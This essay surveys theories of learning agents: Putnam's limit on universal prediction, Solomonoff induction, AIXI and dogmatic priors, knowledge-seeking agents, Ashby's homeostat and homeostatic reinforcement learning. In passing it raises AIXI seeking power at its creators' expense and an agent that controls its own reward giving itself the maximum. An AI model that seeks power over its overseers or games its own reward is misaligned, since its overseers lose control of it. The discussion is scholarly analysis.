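In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that no computable predictor can detect every computable pattern. He was criticising Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. Sterkenburg gives a simplified version of the proof.

No computer program can learn to predict every computable pattern. For any program that predicts the next bit of a string, we can construct a string in which each bit is the one to which the program assigns the lower probability, or 0 if there is a tie. Because the predictor is a program, this procedure is one too, so the string is a computable pattern. But the predictor never gives the right bit a probability above one half, so its log loss is at least 1 bit per prediction, while a program that generates the string can predict it perfectly.

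The two-member mixture fails on the very simple string 1, 0, 0, 0, and so on. It initially gives 0 a probability slightly above one half, so the first bit is a 1. This eliminates the alternating predictor and leaves the coin predictor, which always gives 0 and 1 equal probability. Ties go to 0, so every later bit is a 0, and the mixture keeps losing 1 bit each time. Adding a predictor for this string would produce a larger mixture that fails on another string.

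Solomonoff's mixture is exempt from this argument only because no computer can calculate it. Some programs eventually stop producing output, and no general procedure can identify them in advance, so the mixture has to include them, and its probabilities for 0 and 1 can add up to less than 1. A computer can still estimate the probability of a whole string from below, with each estimate at least as good as the last. But the prediction for the next bit is the ratio of two such probabilities, and estimates of a ratio can move up or down, so nobody can tell how close they are to the true value.

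Sterkenburg uses another argument of Putnam's kind to show that no method could approach the predictions steadily from below. If one did, a program could supply 1s until the estimated probability of another 1 passed one half, insert a 0, and start again. The predictions would never settle on the resulting string, even though it is computable. Anyone approximating the predictions would also have to stop at some estimate. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the resulting predictor is computable and Putnam's original argument applies to it. Any predictor that someone could build therefore misses some computable patterns, and its inductive bias determines which.

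### Simplicity or accessibility

Supporters of Solomonoff induction often say it justifies Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Sterkenburg doubts this because the proof of the bound uses only the fact that every program has some weight. Giving a particular long program more weight than a short one would change the constants but leave the guarantee in place. The weights must add up to at most 1, so only a limited number of programs can have a weight above any given level, but this is true of any infinite list in any order and is not evidence about whether the world is simple.

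He also doubts that the theory can serve as an ideal, or "gold standard" as Solomonoff called it, for machine learning to approximate. Any working method counts as an approximation under some choice of universal machine and limit on computing time, so advice to approximate the ideal rules out no method. Every computable approximation also loses the universality that made the original attractive.

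Ebtekar and colleagues, writing six months later, replace absolute simplicity with *accessibility*. Information is accessible to a learner if a short instruction can retrieve it. Someone with a web connection can get the text of *Hamlet* with one short command, while someone without one might need the whole play in compressed form. They call everything a learner can draw on its *information vantage point*, and model it as a universal machine with a store of background data, such as a snapshot of the web. Their predictor favours programs that are short when they can use this store.

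They prove that this predictor's loss exceeds any rival's by at most the information about the data that the rival's code adds to the store, plus a constant that depends only on the machine. They measure that information by how many bits the rival's code would save in describing the data. Suppose the data are the results of 1,000 evenly matched games. A rival with all the results already in its code can win by about 1,000 bits, which the theorem allows because those results are 1,000 bits of information about the data. Another rival might have a million random digits in its code that are unrelated to the games. The older bound, −log₂ *w*(*i*), would allow that rival to win by about a million bits, but the new bound allows it almost no advantage.

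A second theorem shows that, on average, a random or deterministic procedure cannot create code that contains much more information about the data than the procedure's own length. If everything a designer does is computable, as Ebtekar and colleagues assume, designers cannot expect to invent a much better predictor from the information they already have.

The paper acknowledges several limits. The theorems ignore computing time, and they guarantee only that no method within reach would predict much better, not that the predictions will be accurate. The main theorem also holds only for log loss. If the predictor must commit to 0 or 1 and is scored by its number of mistakes, an adversary can construct a string on which it is always wrong, even though either "always 0" or "always 1" would be right at least half the time. Somebody must also choose the reference machine, although Ebtekar and colleagues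 think the choice matters little if that machine has short interpreters for the languages people use.

Predictions also depend on whether past data count as experience or as background. After a long run of 0s, a predictor that has experienced them gives a 1 a probability close to zero. A predictor that starts afresh, with the same 0s only as background, keeps the probability of a 1 above some fixed positive level however long the run was, because it does not count the earlier bits against hypotheses such as "always 1".

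Sterkenburg's objection to Occam's razor seems right, and the accessibility theorem is not an attempt to rescue the razor in its old form. The theorem does give a better answer to which machine to use, since what a learner can look up is a fact about its situation. It is less helpful for approximations. Ebtekar and colleagues note that a computer could run all programs in parallel, halving a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length. This method competes with any rival that is both short and fast, but the extra running time grows exponentially with the rival's length. For a 100-bit rival, the factor would be about 10³⁰. The theorem also does not guarantee that accessible rules are likely to be true.

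The two papers also interpret neural networks' preference for simple functions differently. Ebtekar and colleagues see it as a sign that networks are moving towards universal induction. Sterkenburg sees it as one particular bias and thinks researchers still have to find out which data it suits. The evidence so far is compatible with both views.

### AIXI and its reward

AIXI uses the same kind of mixture, but each program in it is a possible environment. At every step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward, usually a number between 0 and 1. Each environment gives probabilities for the next observation and reward, based on everything that has happened so far. AIXI takes the action with the highest expected future reward, averaged over the environments by weight. Later rewards usually count for less. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI starts out uncertain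 about both how its environment works and what earns reward there. AIXI is optimal only on average over the weighted environments, and other agents can do better in particular ones.

| Built-in part | Solomonoff induction | AIXI |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Receives one bit at a time and gives a probability for the next | Receives observations and rewards, and chooses among a finite set of actions |
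| Learning rule | Bayes' rule | Bayes' rule |
| Inductive bias | The starting weights of all programs, which depend on the choice of machine | The starting weights of all environments that a program can describe, which also depend on it |
| Standard of evaluation | Log loss, in the theorems about it | Total future reward |

In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), Legg and Hutter explain why they gave the agent a separate reward signal. They thought that an agent with no objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but that its intelligence would have no observable consequences. Building in one particular goal would limit the agent to that goal, and explaining a goal in words would require it to understand language. A signal that indicates how well the agent is doing avoids both problems. They grant that this fixes the agent's goal "in a sense", since it always maximises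 reward, but different tasks, such as a game or a puzzle, can earn that reward. They compare this with training an animal, which may always want treats but has to learn which trick earns them.

Without a reward signal, every action has an expected total reward of zero, so AIXI has no basis for choosing between actions. It could still learn to predict the consequences of whatever it did. This supports the claim about purpose within Hutter's framework, but it does not prove that every possible learner needs a reward signal, because Hutter defined AIXI to maximize reward.

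Legg and Hutter also considered where the reward should come from. In humans it is built in, as with the pain of touching something hot, so they thought the most accurate model would have a separate goal system that interprets the environment and rewards the agent. If the agent had complete control of its reward, the framework would be meaningless, because a perfect agent would always give itself the maximum.

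### A prior that experience never corrects

A bad choice of machine increases a pure predictor's total loss by a limited number of bits. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI has no similar guarantee. For any computable policy (a rule for choosing actions), they construct a universal prior, which they call a *dogmatic prior*, that keeps AIXI following that policy.

Suppose AIXI can press one of two buttons. The left button gives a reward of 0.1 each time, and the right one would give 1. The policy is always to press left. The dogmatic prior puts about 99 per cent of its weight on one environment and the remaining 1 per cent on an ordinary universal mixture. The first environment behaves exactly like the mixture as long as the agent presses left, but once the agent presses right, all later rewards are zero.

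If AIXI expects a reward of about 0.1 per step from pressing left, it will not press right. The punishing environment has 99 per cent of the weight and gives no reward after a right press, so the expected reward from pressing right is at most about 0.01, even if the ordinary mixture predicts the maximum of 1. AIXI would consider pressing right only if the reward it expected from pressing left fell to about 0.01. Pressing left never produces evidence against the punishing environment, because both parts of the prior predict the same results for as long as the agent does it. The weights therefore stay at 99 to 1, and AIXI never learns what reward the right button gives.

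A predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, so the data can correct a bad prior, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. AIXI learns to predict the reward from its own policy, but it may never learn what reward it would have received by acting differently. A dogmatic prior makes AIXI expect punishment if it departs from a particular policy. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly guessed bit, such a prior can keep AIXI to a policy that is right a third of the time, which is worse than guessing at random. This can't happen to an AIXI that maximizes only the next reward, because later punishment doesn't affect its choices.

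These priors also undermine the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible. Legg and Hutter measure an agent's intelligence by its average reward over all environments, weighted by a universal prior, and AIXI gets the highest score if it uses the same prior. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if its universal prior differs from the one in the measure. Under some universal priors, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum.

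Leike and Hutter regard the machines behind these results as unnatural, but a rule requiring short interpreters would not exclude them all. For a threshold of 0.01, the dogmatic machine can run the ordinary machine's programs with a 7-bit interpreter.

A common remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks an environment at random according to its beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were real. Leike and Hutter discuss another exploring agent, BayesExp, whose average performance eventually approaches the best possible from its current position, regardless of the choice of machine. But this can require actions that the agent expects to be very harmful or dangerous. An agent that has walked into a trap can also meet the standard, because no agent could get much reward from there. A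 designer also has to build in the exploration rule.

### Replacing the reward

Wyeth and Hutter's *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) generalises AIXI so that it needs no reward signal. The agent instead chooses actions to maximise the expected value of a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each possible history of actions and observations. The aim is to let designers specify what the agent pursues, partly because AIXI might seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they gave it. Someone still has to supply the utility function, and not every function works. Suppose an agent receives 1 − 1/*t* for first pressing a button at step *t*, and nothing for later presses. Waiting one more step is always better, so no policy is optimal, and an agent that always waits gets nothing.

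Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) objected that AIXI is not fully autonomous because a "teacher" has to define its rewards. It proposed an agent with no teacher, whose goal is to explore its world completely. The early versions sought observations they considered improbable, and *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that random noise distracts such an agent. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) describes a version that instead seeks *information gain*, which is how much an observation is expected to change the agent's beliefs.

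For example, suppose an agent gives equal probability to a box being empty or full. Opening the box settles the question, for a gain of 1 bit. A fair coin toss is just as hard to predict, but its result has no bearing on the box or on anything else the agent is unsure about, so the gain from watching it is zero. An agent that seeks improbable observations would value the box and the coin equally, and could watch coin tosses forever. Orseau and his colleagues show that their agent does not treat noise as information and avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps.

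These agents need no teacher, but their designers chose information gain as their standard of evaluation, and nothing an agent discovers can change that. The standard also depends on the agent's prior. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of such agents, treats knowledge as an objective quantity only relative to a choice of models and prior. If an agent's prior made it almost certain that the box was full, it would expect to learn almost nothing by opening the box and would have little reason to look inside.

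## Ashby's homeostat: a machine whose only goal is to stay within limits

In 1948 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine he called the homeostat out of magnets, water troughs and switches. It has four needles, and whenever one swings too far from its centre, the machine changes its own wiring until the needle comes back. Unlike AIXI, it makes no predictions and receives no reward signal.

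### Essential variables

In *Design for a Brain* (1952), Ashby set out to explain why learning usually changes behaviour for the better. His standard example was a kitten meeting a fire for the first time. It may sniff at the flames, stalk them like a mouse, or sit so far away that it stays cold. An experienced cat sits where its skin is comfortably warm and moves back if the fire burns more fiercely. Ashby needed a definition of "better" that did not depend on what an observer thinks the cat ought to do.

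Ashby defined behaviour as adaptive if it keeps an animal's *essential variables*, the internal quantities on which its survival depends, within physiological limits. Glucose in the blood, for example, should stay between about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent. If it falls below about 0.07, the adrenal glands secrete adrenaline, which makes the liver release more glucose. That mechanism is inborn, but learned behaviour can also keep a variable within limits, as when a cat regulates its skin temperature. Ashby thought the definition covered much of civilised life, including motor cars, whose roofs keep us dry and whose brakes limit the stress on our bones, though it explains features such as the car radio less well.

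### Four needles and their switches

Each of the homeostat's four units has a pivoted magnet carrying a wire that dips into a trough of water with an electrode at each end. The wire picks up a voltage that controls the unit's output current, which is zero when the magnet is central and grows as it swings away. This current flows through coils in the other three units and pushes their magnets. Two controls on the way set the direction and strength of the push.

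With some settings of these controls, the needles return to the centre after any small push. With others, they drive one another further out, which Ashby called a runaway.

Ashby could set the controls by hand or leave them to stepping switches. Each unit has one switch with 25 positions, so the four switches provide 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. He took the values at each position from a published table of random numbers. When a needle swings about 45 degrees from the centre, it closes a relay, and that unit's switch moves on one position every two or three seconds until the needle comes back. The order of the positions is fixed, so nothing is random once the machine is running. But how one setting fails does not affect which setting comes next.

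Ashby called such a system *ultrastable*. An ordinary stable system, such as a thermostat, returns to its resting state after a disturbance. An ultrastable system also contains quantities, such as the switch positions, that stay constant until the other variables reach certain critical values, and then jump to new values. The switches therefore keep changing until they reach a setting that keeps the needles away from those critical values.

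### Recovering from a reversed connection

In one demonstration Ashby connected only two units. He controlled the effect of needle 1 on needle 2 by hand, and a stepping switch controlled the effect of needle 2 on needle 1.

| Stage | Needle 1 pushes needle 2 | Needle 2 pushes needle 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The opposite way | The same way | Both return to the centre after a push |
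| Ashby reverses the first connection | The same way | The same way | Each push comes back as a further push, and the needles run away |
| The switch moves one position | The same way | The opposite way | Both return to the centre again |

The machine had compensated for Ashby's reversal with one of its own. When Ashby reversed his connection again, the switch moved three times before reaching a setting that worked.

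Ashby also tested the machine with complications he had not thought of when designing it. In one test he joined two needles with a light glass fibre, so they had to move together. This made the system unstable, and the switches moved until they reached a stable setting. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable again, because the new setting was stable only with the fibre in place.

### Goal-seeking without knowledge of the world

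Ashby saw nothing mysterious in goal-seeking. Thermostats do it, and so do anti-aircraft guns that correct their aim using radar echoes from their own bursting shells. But someone has to connect these machines correctly. If an engineer connects an automatic pilot to an aeroplane's ailerons the wrong way round, it increases any small roll until the plane turns over. An ultrastable pilot would also begin by making the roll worse, but the growing roll would trip its switches, which would keep moving until the pilot's actions levelled the plane. It would need no built-in information about ailerons. Ashby concluded that one could safely connect such a pilot at random, although that assumes it finds a good setting before the plane crashes.

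He argued that this greatly reduces what a designer, or a set of genes, has to specify. To make an ordinary linear system of a thousand variables stable, someone must adjust at least a thousand quantities correctly. For an ultrastable system he listed six requirements, whatever its size:

- The animal and its environment together must form a system whose present state determines what it does next.
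- The system must be active.
- The species must have defined essential variables.
- There must be quantities that change in jumps.
- The critical values that trigger the jumps must all be of a similar kind.
- Those values must bear the right relation to the limits of the essential variables, so that behaviour changes before the animal comes to serious harm.

| Built-in part | The homeostat |
|---|---|
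| Interface | Each unit receives currents from the units connected to it, and sends out a current that depends on its needle's position |
| Learning rule | A unit's switch moves on while its needle is out of bounds, and otherwise stays where it is |
| Inductive bias | The machine can use only the settings on its switches, tries them in a fixed order, and keeps any setting that has not yet failed |
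| Standard of evaluation | Each needle should be within about 45 degrees of the centre |

The limits determine the goal. If the critical values surround the range from 0 to 5, the system settles on behaviour that keeps the variable in that range. If someone moves them to surround 15 to 20, the system settles on behaviour that keeps the variable there instead. Changing what the system senses also changes its goal. Ashby imagined a mobile machine that seeks bright light. With a red filter over its light sensor, it would seek red places and avoid green ones, and with a green filter it would do the reverse.

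Ashby illustrated the lack of a working alarm with a medical report by Boyd and Nie about a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain. When she was one, her parents noticed that her arm was crooked, and X-rays showed a fracture and dislocation, though she had given no sign of injury. Several times her mother smelt burning flesh and found her leaning calmly against the hot stove. Her skin had the same limits as anyone else's, but damage to it did not make her change what she was doing.

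The homeostat also cannot avoid sudden dangers. Suppose that when the needles reach one particular position, a spring is released and drags them out of bounds. Nothing warns the machine as the needles approach that position, so it does nothing to avoid it. Ashby noted that animals have the same weakness, which is why traps work and why people who poison vermin make sure the first dose is lethal.

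### How long random search takes

Finding a setting that works under several conditions is much harder than finding one that works under a single condition. When Ashby flipped one connection back and forth, the switches moved until they reached a setting that was stable with the connection in either position. But suppose a setting has a one in ten chance of working in any given environment, and finding one that works in a single environment takes a second on average. Finding one that works in three environments then takes 100 seconds, and finding one that works in twenty takes 3.2 billion centuries.

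The same difficulty arises in a single environment with many variables. Ashby assumed that each variable has a constant chance *p* of becoming stable in any second, independently of the others, and compared three arrangements of *N* variables.

| Arrangement | Average wait | With *p* = ½ and *N* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All must become stable in the same second | 1/*p*ᴺ | About 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries |
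| They become stable one after another, and each stays stable | *N*/*p* | 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes |
| All search at once, and each stays stable when it succeeds | Roughly 1/*p* | A few seconds |

In the first arrangement, the chance of success in any second is one half multiplied by itself a thousand times. In the second, each variable takes two seconds on average, and a thousand of them take their turns. Ashby gave the third formula only as an order of magnitude. A single variable takes two seconds on average, and the slowest of a thousand would take about 11. (He printed 8 minutes and half a second for the last two cases, which do not follow from his formulas, but the slips make no difference to his argument.)

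Ashby gave a more familiar example using the last digits of passing cars' number plates. Seeing ten consecutive plates end in 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9 would take about ten billion cars. If one can wait for a 0, then for a 1, and so on, ignoring the cars in between, it takes only about a hundred.

All three arrangements have the same goal, which is for every variable to end up stable. The time this takes depends on whether a part that has become stable can stay as it is while the others keep changing. In the homeostat it usually can't. Each needle has its own relay, so only the units whose needles are outside their limits change their settings, but all the needles affect one another, and a change in one unit can upset the rest. The machine also loses its old settings when it adapts to a new environment, so it has to start from scratch if the first one returns, whereas a child who learns what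 two times three is does not forget two times two.

In some animals, different parts of the body learn separately. Ashby cites an experiment by G. Parker, who fed one side of a sea anemone's mouth bits of meat alternating with filter paper soaked in meat juice. After eight or ten trials, that side accepted only the meat. The other side still accepted both and had to learn the difference for itself.

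But completely separate parts cannot coordinate. Whether the teeth bite the tongue when it moves depends on what the jaw is doing, and if tongue and jaw learned separately, neither could take account of the other. Ashby concluded that a system of wholly independent parts adapts quickly but cannot represent a complex animal, and he spent much of the rest of his book on systems whose parts are connected only some of the time.

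A division into parts is a kind of inductive bias, because it assumes that what works for one part will go on working whatever the others do. Ashby's six requirements do not include such a division, so they are enough for a small machine to seek a goal, but a large one would almost never reach its goal without some further structure that suits its environment. The large machine would still have plenty of settings to try, since Ashby calculated that 35 two-way switches would provide enough for a person to use ten new ones every second for seventy years.

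### Does the homeostat have a purpose?

Five years before the homeostat, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow argued in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) that some machines have purposes of their own. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The paper became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

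Rosenblueth and colleagues called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". By a goal they meant a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. A target-seeking torpedo qualifies, but a clock does not, because it moves towards no final condition. They reserved "teleological" for purposeful behaviour under negative feedback, in which the distance from the goal controls what the object does next. This removed the old objection that a purpose would have to be a future event causing a present one, since the torpedo responds to its present error.

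A homeostat that has settled fits this definition well. Its search for a setting fits less well, because the 1943 paper classes random behaviour as purposeless. But in *Understanding Adaptive Behavior and Thought as Purposeful Evolution*, Cziko argues that blind trials can serve a purpose if a fixed reference level determines which of them to keep. The bacterium *E. coli*, for example, swims straight while it is getting closer to food, and otherwise tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. Each direction is random, but the bacterium still reaches the food. In the homeostat, the 45-degree limit serves as the reference level.

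The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, argued that the 1943 paper's definitions were far too loose. The paper counts any change in an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour, so a motionless object "behaves" whenever things move around it. It also never defines "correlation", which ordinarily means only that two things stand in some mutual relation. On that reading, almost any outcome could count as a goal. Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify a machine's goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes. He held that purpose requires beliefs and desires, but he used those terms broadly. For example, a man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he never thought about it.

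Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, remarking that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in the paper. In a passage that *The Engineering of Purpose* reproduces, they asked readers to imagine a car following a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour whether a person was driving it or mechanical sense organs and controls were guiding it.

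The example works well for behaviour, since the man has to dodge the same way in either case. It does not address the view that having a purpose means wanting something. Taylor was also right that the definition is vague, as the 1943 paper itself says.

Ashby's experiments suggest a better way to identify a machine's goal: interfere with the machine and see what it restores. He reversed connections and tied needles together, and each time the switches stopped only when the needles were back within their limits. An observer could discover this without asking him what the machine was for. The test still leaves some ambiguity, because although the needles usually settle at the centre, the switches would also stay still if the needles swung forever inside the limits. Ashby noted that small random knocks tend to eliminate the switch settings that allow this swinging, because the knocks push the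 needles past the limits.

Ashby used "goal-seeking" very broadly, even for a pendulum returning to its lowest point. A term that broad tells us little about learners. The homeostat differs from a pendulum because it tries another way of reaching its goal when the current one fails. Ashby also claimed that all isolated systems whose present state determines their next one move towards equilibrium. Cosma Shalizi, in *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, objects that some chaotic systems instead wander through nearly all their possible states, though he thinks that Ashby "really was on to something". William Powers (1978), who developed a theory of behaviour based on feedback, judged that no argument about inner purposes had yet settled the issue, including the 1943 paper and his own.

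The claim that a learner needs a standard it did not choose does not depend on how one defines purpose. Ashby chose the 45-degree limit, and the switches cannot change it. An engineer could add another switch that moved the limit, but something would then have to determine when that switch should move and stop.

The homeostat's limit also matters less than an animal's limits on blood glucose, because an animal dies if its glucose falls too low, while a homeostat with a needle at 60 degrees is undamaged. Some later researchers kept Ashby's idea of limits and defined reward as a return towards set points. Others hold that genuine norms can arise only from an organism's own organisation.

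## Agents rewarded for restoring their internal balance

A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food by finding out which actions have helped and repeating them. The homeostat cannot do this, and instead steps through its settings until its needles stay within limits. Theories of reinforcement learning, in which a learner changes its behaviour to get more reward, can explain the rat's progress, but they usually take the reward as given. Some psychologists define reward as whatever animals seek, but then saying that animals seek reward explains nothing.

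In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) tried to break this circle by defining an outcome as rewarding to the extent that it moves the body's internal variables towards their set points, the values the body has to maintain. The idea goes back to the psychologist Clark Hull, whose drive-reduction theory dominated research on motivation in the 1940s and 1950s.

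### Drive and reward

An agent's *drive* is the overall distance of its internal variables from their set points. If *d*₁ is the deviation of the first variable, *d*₂ that of the second, and so on, then

*D* = (|*d*₁|ⁿ + |*d*₂|ⁿ + …)¹ᐟᵐ

The reward for a step is the amount by which the drive falls, *D*(*t*) − *D*(*t* + 1), so a step that increases the drive brings a negative reward. The numbers *m* and *n* set the shape of the function. When both are 2, the drive is ordinary straight-line, or Euclidean, distance. (The 2014 paper says that this happens when both are 1, which is a slip.)

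Suppose an agent lacks 6 units of food and nothing else. Its drive is 6, and a 6-unit meal reduces the drive to 0, for a reward of 6. If the agent also lacks 8 units of water, its drive is √(36 + 64) = 10. The same meal now reduces the drive only to 8, for a reward of 2. Drinking 8 units of water instead would reduce the drive to 6, for a reward of 4. An animal that is both hungry and thirsty should therefore work less hard for food than one that is only hungry, and in this example it should drink first. If the agent lacks nothing, the same meal raises its drive from 0 to 6, for a reward of −6.

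This competition between needs depends on the formula for drive. Several later simulations use the square of the distance. The meal is then worth 36 to both agents (100 − 64 and 36 − 0), so thirst does not change the value of food.

### Why the path matters only with discounting

To discount rewards is to count later ones for less, by multiplying a reward *t* steps away by γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with discounting, the behaviour that earns the most reward is also the behaviour that keeps the body closest to its set points over time. The total discounted reward is

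*R* = (*D*₀ − *D*₁) + γ(*D*₁ − *D*₂) + γ²(*D*₂ − *D*₃) + …

Every drive after the first appears twice, once subtracted and once added back with an extra factor of γ. Collecting the terms gives

*R* = *D*₀ − (1 − γ)(*D*₁ + γ*D*₂ + γ²*D*₃ + …)

The second bracket is the total discounted deviation from the set points. The agent can't change its starting drive *D*₀, and 1 − γ is positive, so it can increase *R* only by reducing the total deviation.

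Without discounting, γ is 1 and the second bracket disappears. The intermediate drives in the sum cancel, leaving the starting drive minus the final drive. The table applies this to the agent that lacks 6 units of food and 8 of water.

| What the agent does | Drive after each step | Rewards | Total, undiscounted | Total, γ = 0.9 | Discounted deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks, then eats | 6, 0 | 4, 6 | 10 | 9.4 | 6 |
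| Eats, then drinks | 8, 0 | 2, 8 | 10 | 9.2 | 8 |
| Lets the deficits grow to 30 and 40, then removes both | 50, 0 | −40, 50 | 10 | 5 | 50 |

An agent that does not discount future rewards has no reason to avoid the third course, even if a drive of 50 would kill a real animal. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals need to discount to stay stable, and suggest that this is why they do. The conclusion depends on rewarding *changes* in drive. An agent that instead lost, at every step, points equal to its current drive would prefer drinking first even without discounting, because it would lose 6 points instead of 8.

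The theorem also holds whatever the set points are. An agent with a body temperature set point of 60°C would maximise its reward by heating itself to a lethal temperature.

In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) objected that the original framework treats regulation as a task that ends and assumes the agent's internal state stays fixed while it is idle. They rewrote the theory in continuous time, with needs that grow even at rest. Their simulated agent learned to keep itself fed from two food sources while managing muscle fatigue and sleep.

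### Hungry rats and risky choices

If *n* is greater than *m* and both are above 1, the theory predicts several familiar facts about animals. For example, with *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, the drive for a single need is the square of the deficit. If an agent lacks 6 units of food, the first 3 units are worth 36 − 9 = 27 and the next 3 are worth 9. Food is therefore worth more to a hungrier animal, and a larger portion is worth more than a smaller one, though doubling a portion less than doubles its value. In experiments, rats tolerate steeper increases in the number of lever presses required for food when they are hungrier or the portions are larger. One need can also weaken another, as when a shortage of calcium reduces an animal's appetite for phosphorus.

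Because each extra unit is worth less than the last, the agent should also avoid risk. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, it learned to prefer a place with a steady food supply to one with the same average supply but larger swings. These results are only modest evidence for the theory, because the researchers chose the range of *m* and *n* that produces them.

Another simulation addresses how an animal can learn to avoid fatal states without visiting them, a problem that Ashby left open. An agent with no prior knowledge starts 30 units from its set point and moves one unit up or down at each step. A long run of steps in the wrong direction is unlikely, and each such step brings a small punishment that makes the agent less likely to repeat it. In a million steps, the agent never went more than 40 units from the set point. This works because the drive rises gradually as the agent approaches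 danger, so it would not protect the agent from a fatal state that comes without warning.

### Anticipation and moving set points

Keramati and Gutkin describe a 1980 experiment in which rats received a daily injection of alcohol after a distinctive cue. Alcohol lowers body temperature, and on the first day the rats' temperature fell markedly. Over eight days this drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves when the cue came.

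A thermostat could not do this, because the temperature is still normal when the cue arrives. Some physiologists explain such cases by *allostasis*, the idea that the body predicts coming demands and adjusts its set points to meet them, instead of correcting errors around fixed ones. Keramati and Gutkin argue that fixed set points are enough if the agent can learn. Warming up early causes a small deviation now but prevents a larger one later, so it reduces the discounted total deviation, and their simulated agents learned to do it.

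In their review of the theory, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) extend this reply to cases where the body moves away from a set point on purpose. A fever raises temperature above its normal value, but it helps clear an infection that would otherwise keep other variables out of balance for longer. They accept that the theory could also include set points that move.

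Khan (2025), in *[Social] Allostasis*, compared fixed and moving set points using groups of six simulated animals that needed food and company. Food was either constant, rose and fell gradually, or switched abruptly between plenty and scarcity. One kind of animal kept its set point for energy at 0.7. In the other, a signal modelled on the stress hormone cortisol could lower the set point as far as 0.5 in hard conditions. Over 24 runs of each condition, the animals with moving set points stayed viable for longer. However, none of the animals learned; they simply chose the action with the largest combination of need and opportunity. The experiment therefore shows that moving set points beat fixed ones in a purely reactive agent, but it did not compare them with the learning agent of the 2014 theory.

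Khan also had to supply the rule that moves the set point, including the baseline of 0.7 to which it drifts back, so even a moving set point depends on something fixed. An agent rewarded for reducing its drives needs this constraint, because if it could move its set points freely, it could match them to its body's current state and never need to eat.

### Sweetness without calories

Rats will work for saccharin, even though it contains no usable energy and so restores nothing. Keramati and Gutkin explain this apparent counterexample by arguing that the brain has to assign a reward before food is digested, so it estimates from taste and smell what the food will do to the body. On this account, saccharin is rewarding because it tastes like something nourishing. The equivalence theorem then holds only as long as the estimates are right on average.

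An experiment with thirsty animals supports the idea that reward depends on an estimate of how much a drink will restore the body's water balance. The animals had learned to peck a green key for water and then had to switch to a yellow one. The yellow key delivered water to the mouth for some animals and the same amount directly into the stomach through a tube for others. Only the first group learned to peck it, so learning depended on tasting the water. When the experimenters divided the water between the two routes, the animals stopped at the same total amount regardless of the split, so the decision to stop depended on the body's actual state.

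The estimate need not be innate. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin cite a 2022 study in which mice learned to prefer fluids that rehydrated them better, which suggests that later effects on the body can correct the estimate based on taste.

Overeating of very rich foods is harder to explain this way. Keramati and Gutkin model it by adding a bonus *T* to the reward, whatever the state of the body. If the drive is the squared distance from the set point and each portion has size *K*, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by *T*/(2*K*). For example, a bonus of 8 on portions of 2 units makes the agent eat as if its set point were 2 units higher. The formula reproduces overeating, but the bonus is a second source of reward, unrelated to restoring balance.

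### A simulated animal with two appetites

In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) tested whether the theory could reproduce how animals eat over long periods. They simulated a four-legged animal with eight motorised joints in a walled arena containing ten red and ten blue balls of food, with each colour supplying a different nutrient. The animal had to learn both how to walk and what to eat.

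Biologists study appetites by giving an animal a single food with the wrong balance of nutrients, so that it has to eat too much of one, too little of the other, or both. Suppose the animal needs 10 units each of a red and a blue nutrient, and the food contains two units of red for every unit of blue. The table lists three compromises that biologists have found in locusts, with the metabolism that produced each one in the simulation.

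| Pattern | Simulated metabolism | Amount eaten in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Get as close as possible to the target | The two nutrients run down separately | 12 red, 6 blue |
| Make the surplus of one equal the shortage of the other | A surplus of one nutrient makes up for a shortage of the other | 13.3 red, 6.7 blue |
| Get one nutrient right and ignore the other | Blue runs down, and the body discards any red | 20 red, 10 blue |

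All the simulated animals had the same reward function, so the differences came from their bodies. The researchers could also move an animal with the first metabolism towards the third pattern by giving deviations in blue more weight, up to sixteen times the weight of red. As the weight on blue grew, the animal controlled red less well, as one would expect if one of its two standards were gradually removed.

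The result does not show that locusts work this way, because the researchers designed each metabolism with a pattern in mind and made red irrelevant in the third. Animals with the first metabolism departed from the expected curve by eating too much when the test food was mostly red. In training, blue balls had always relieved a shortage of blue, so the animals kept collecting them in the test, even though balls of both colours then had the same contents.

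| Built-in part | Keramati and Gutkin's agent | The simulated animal |
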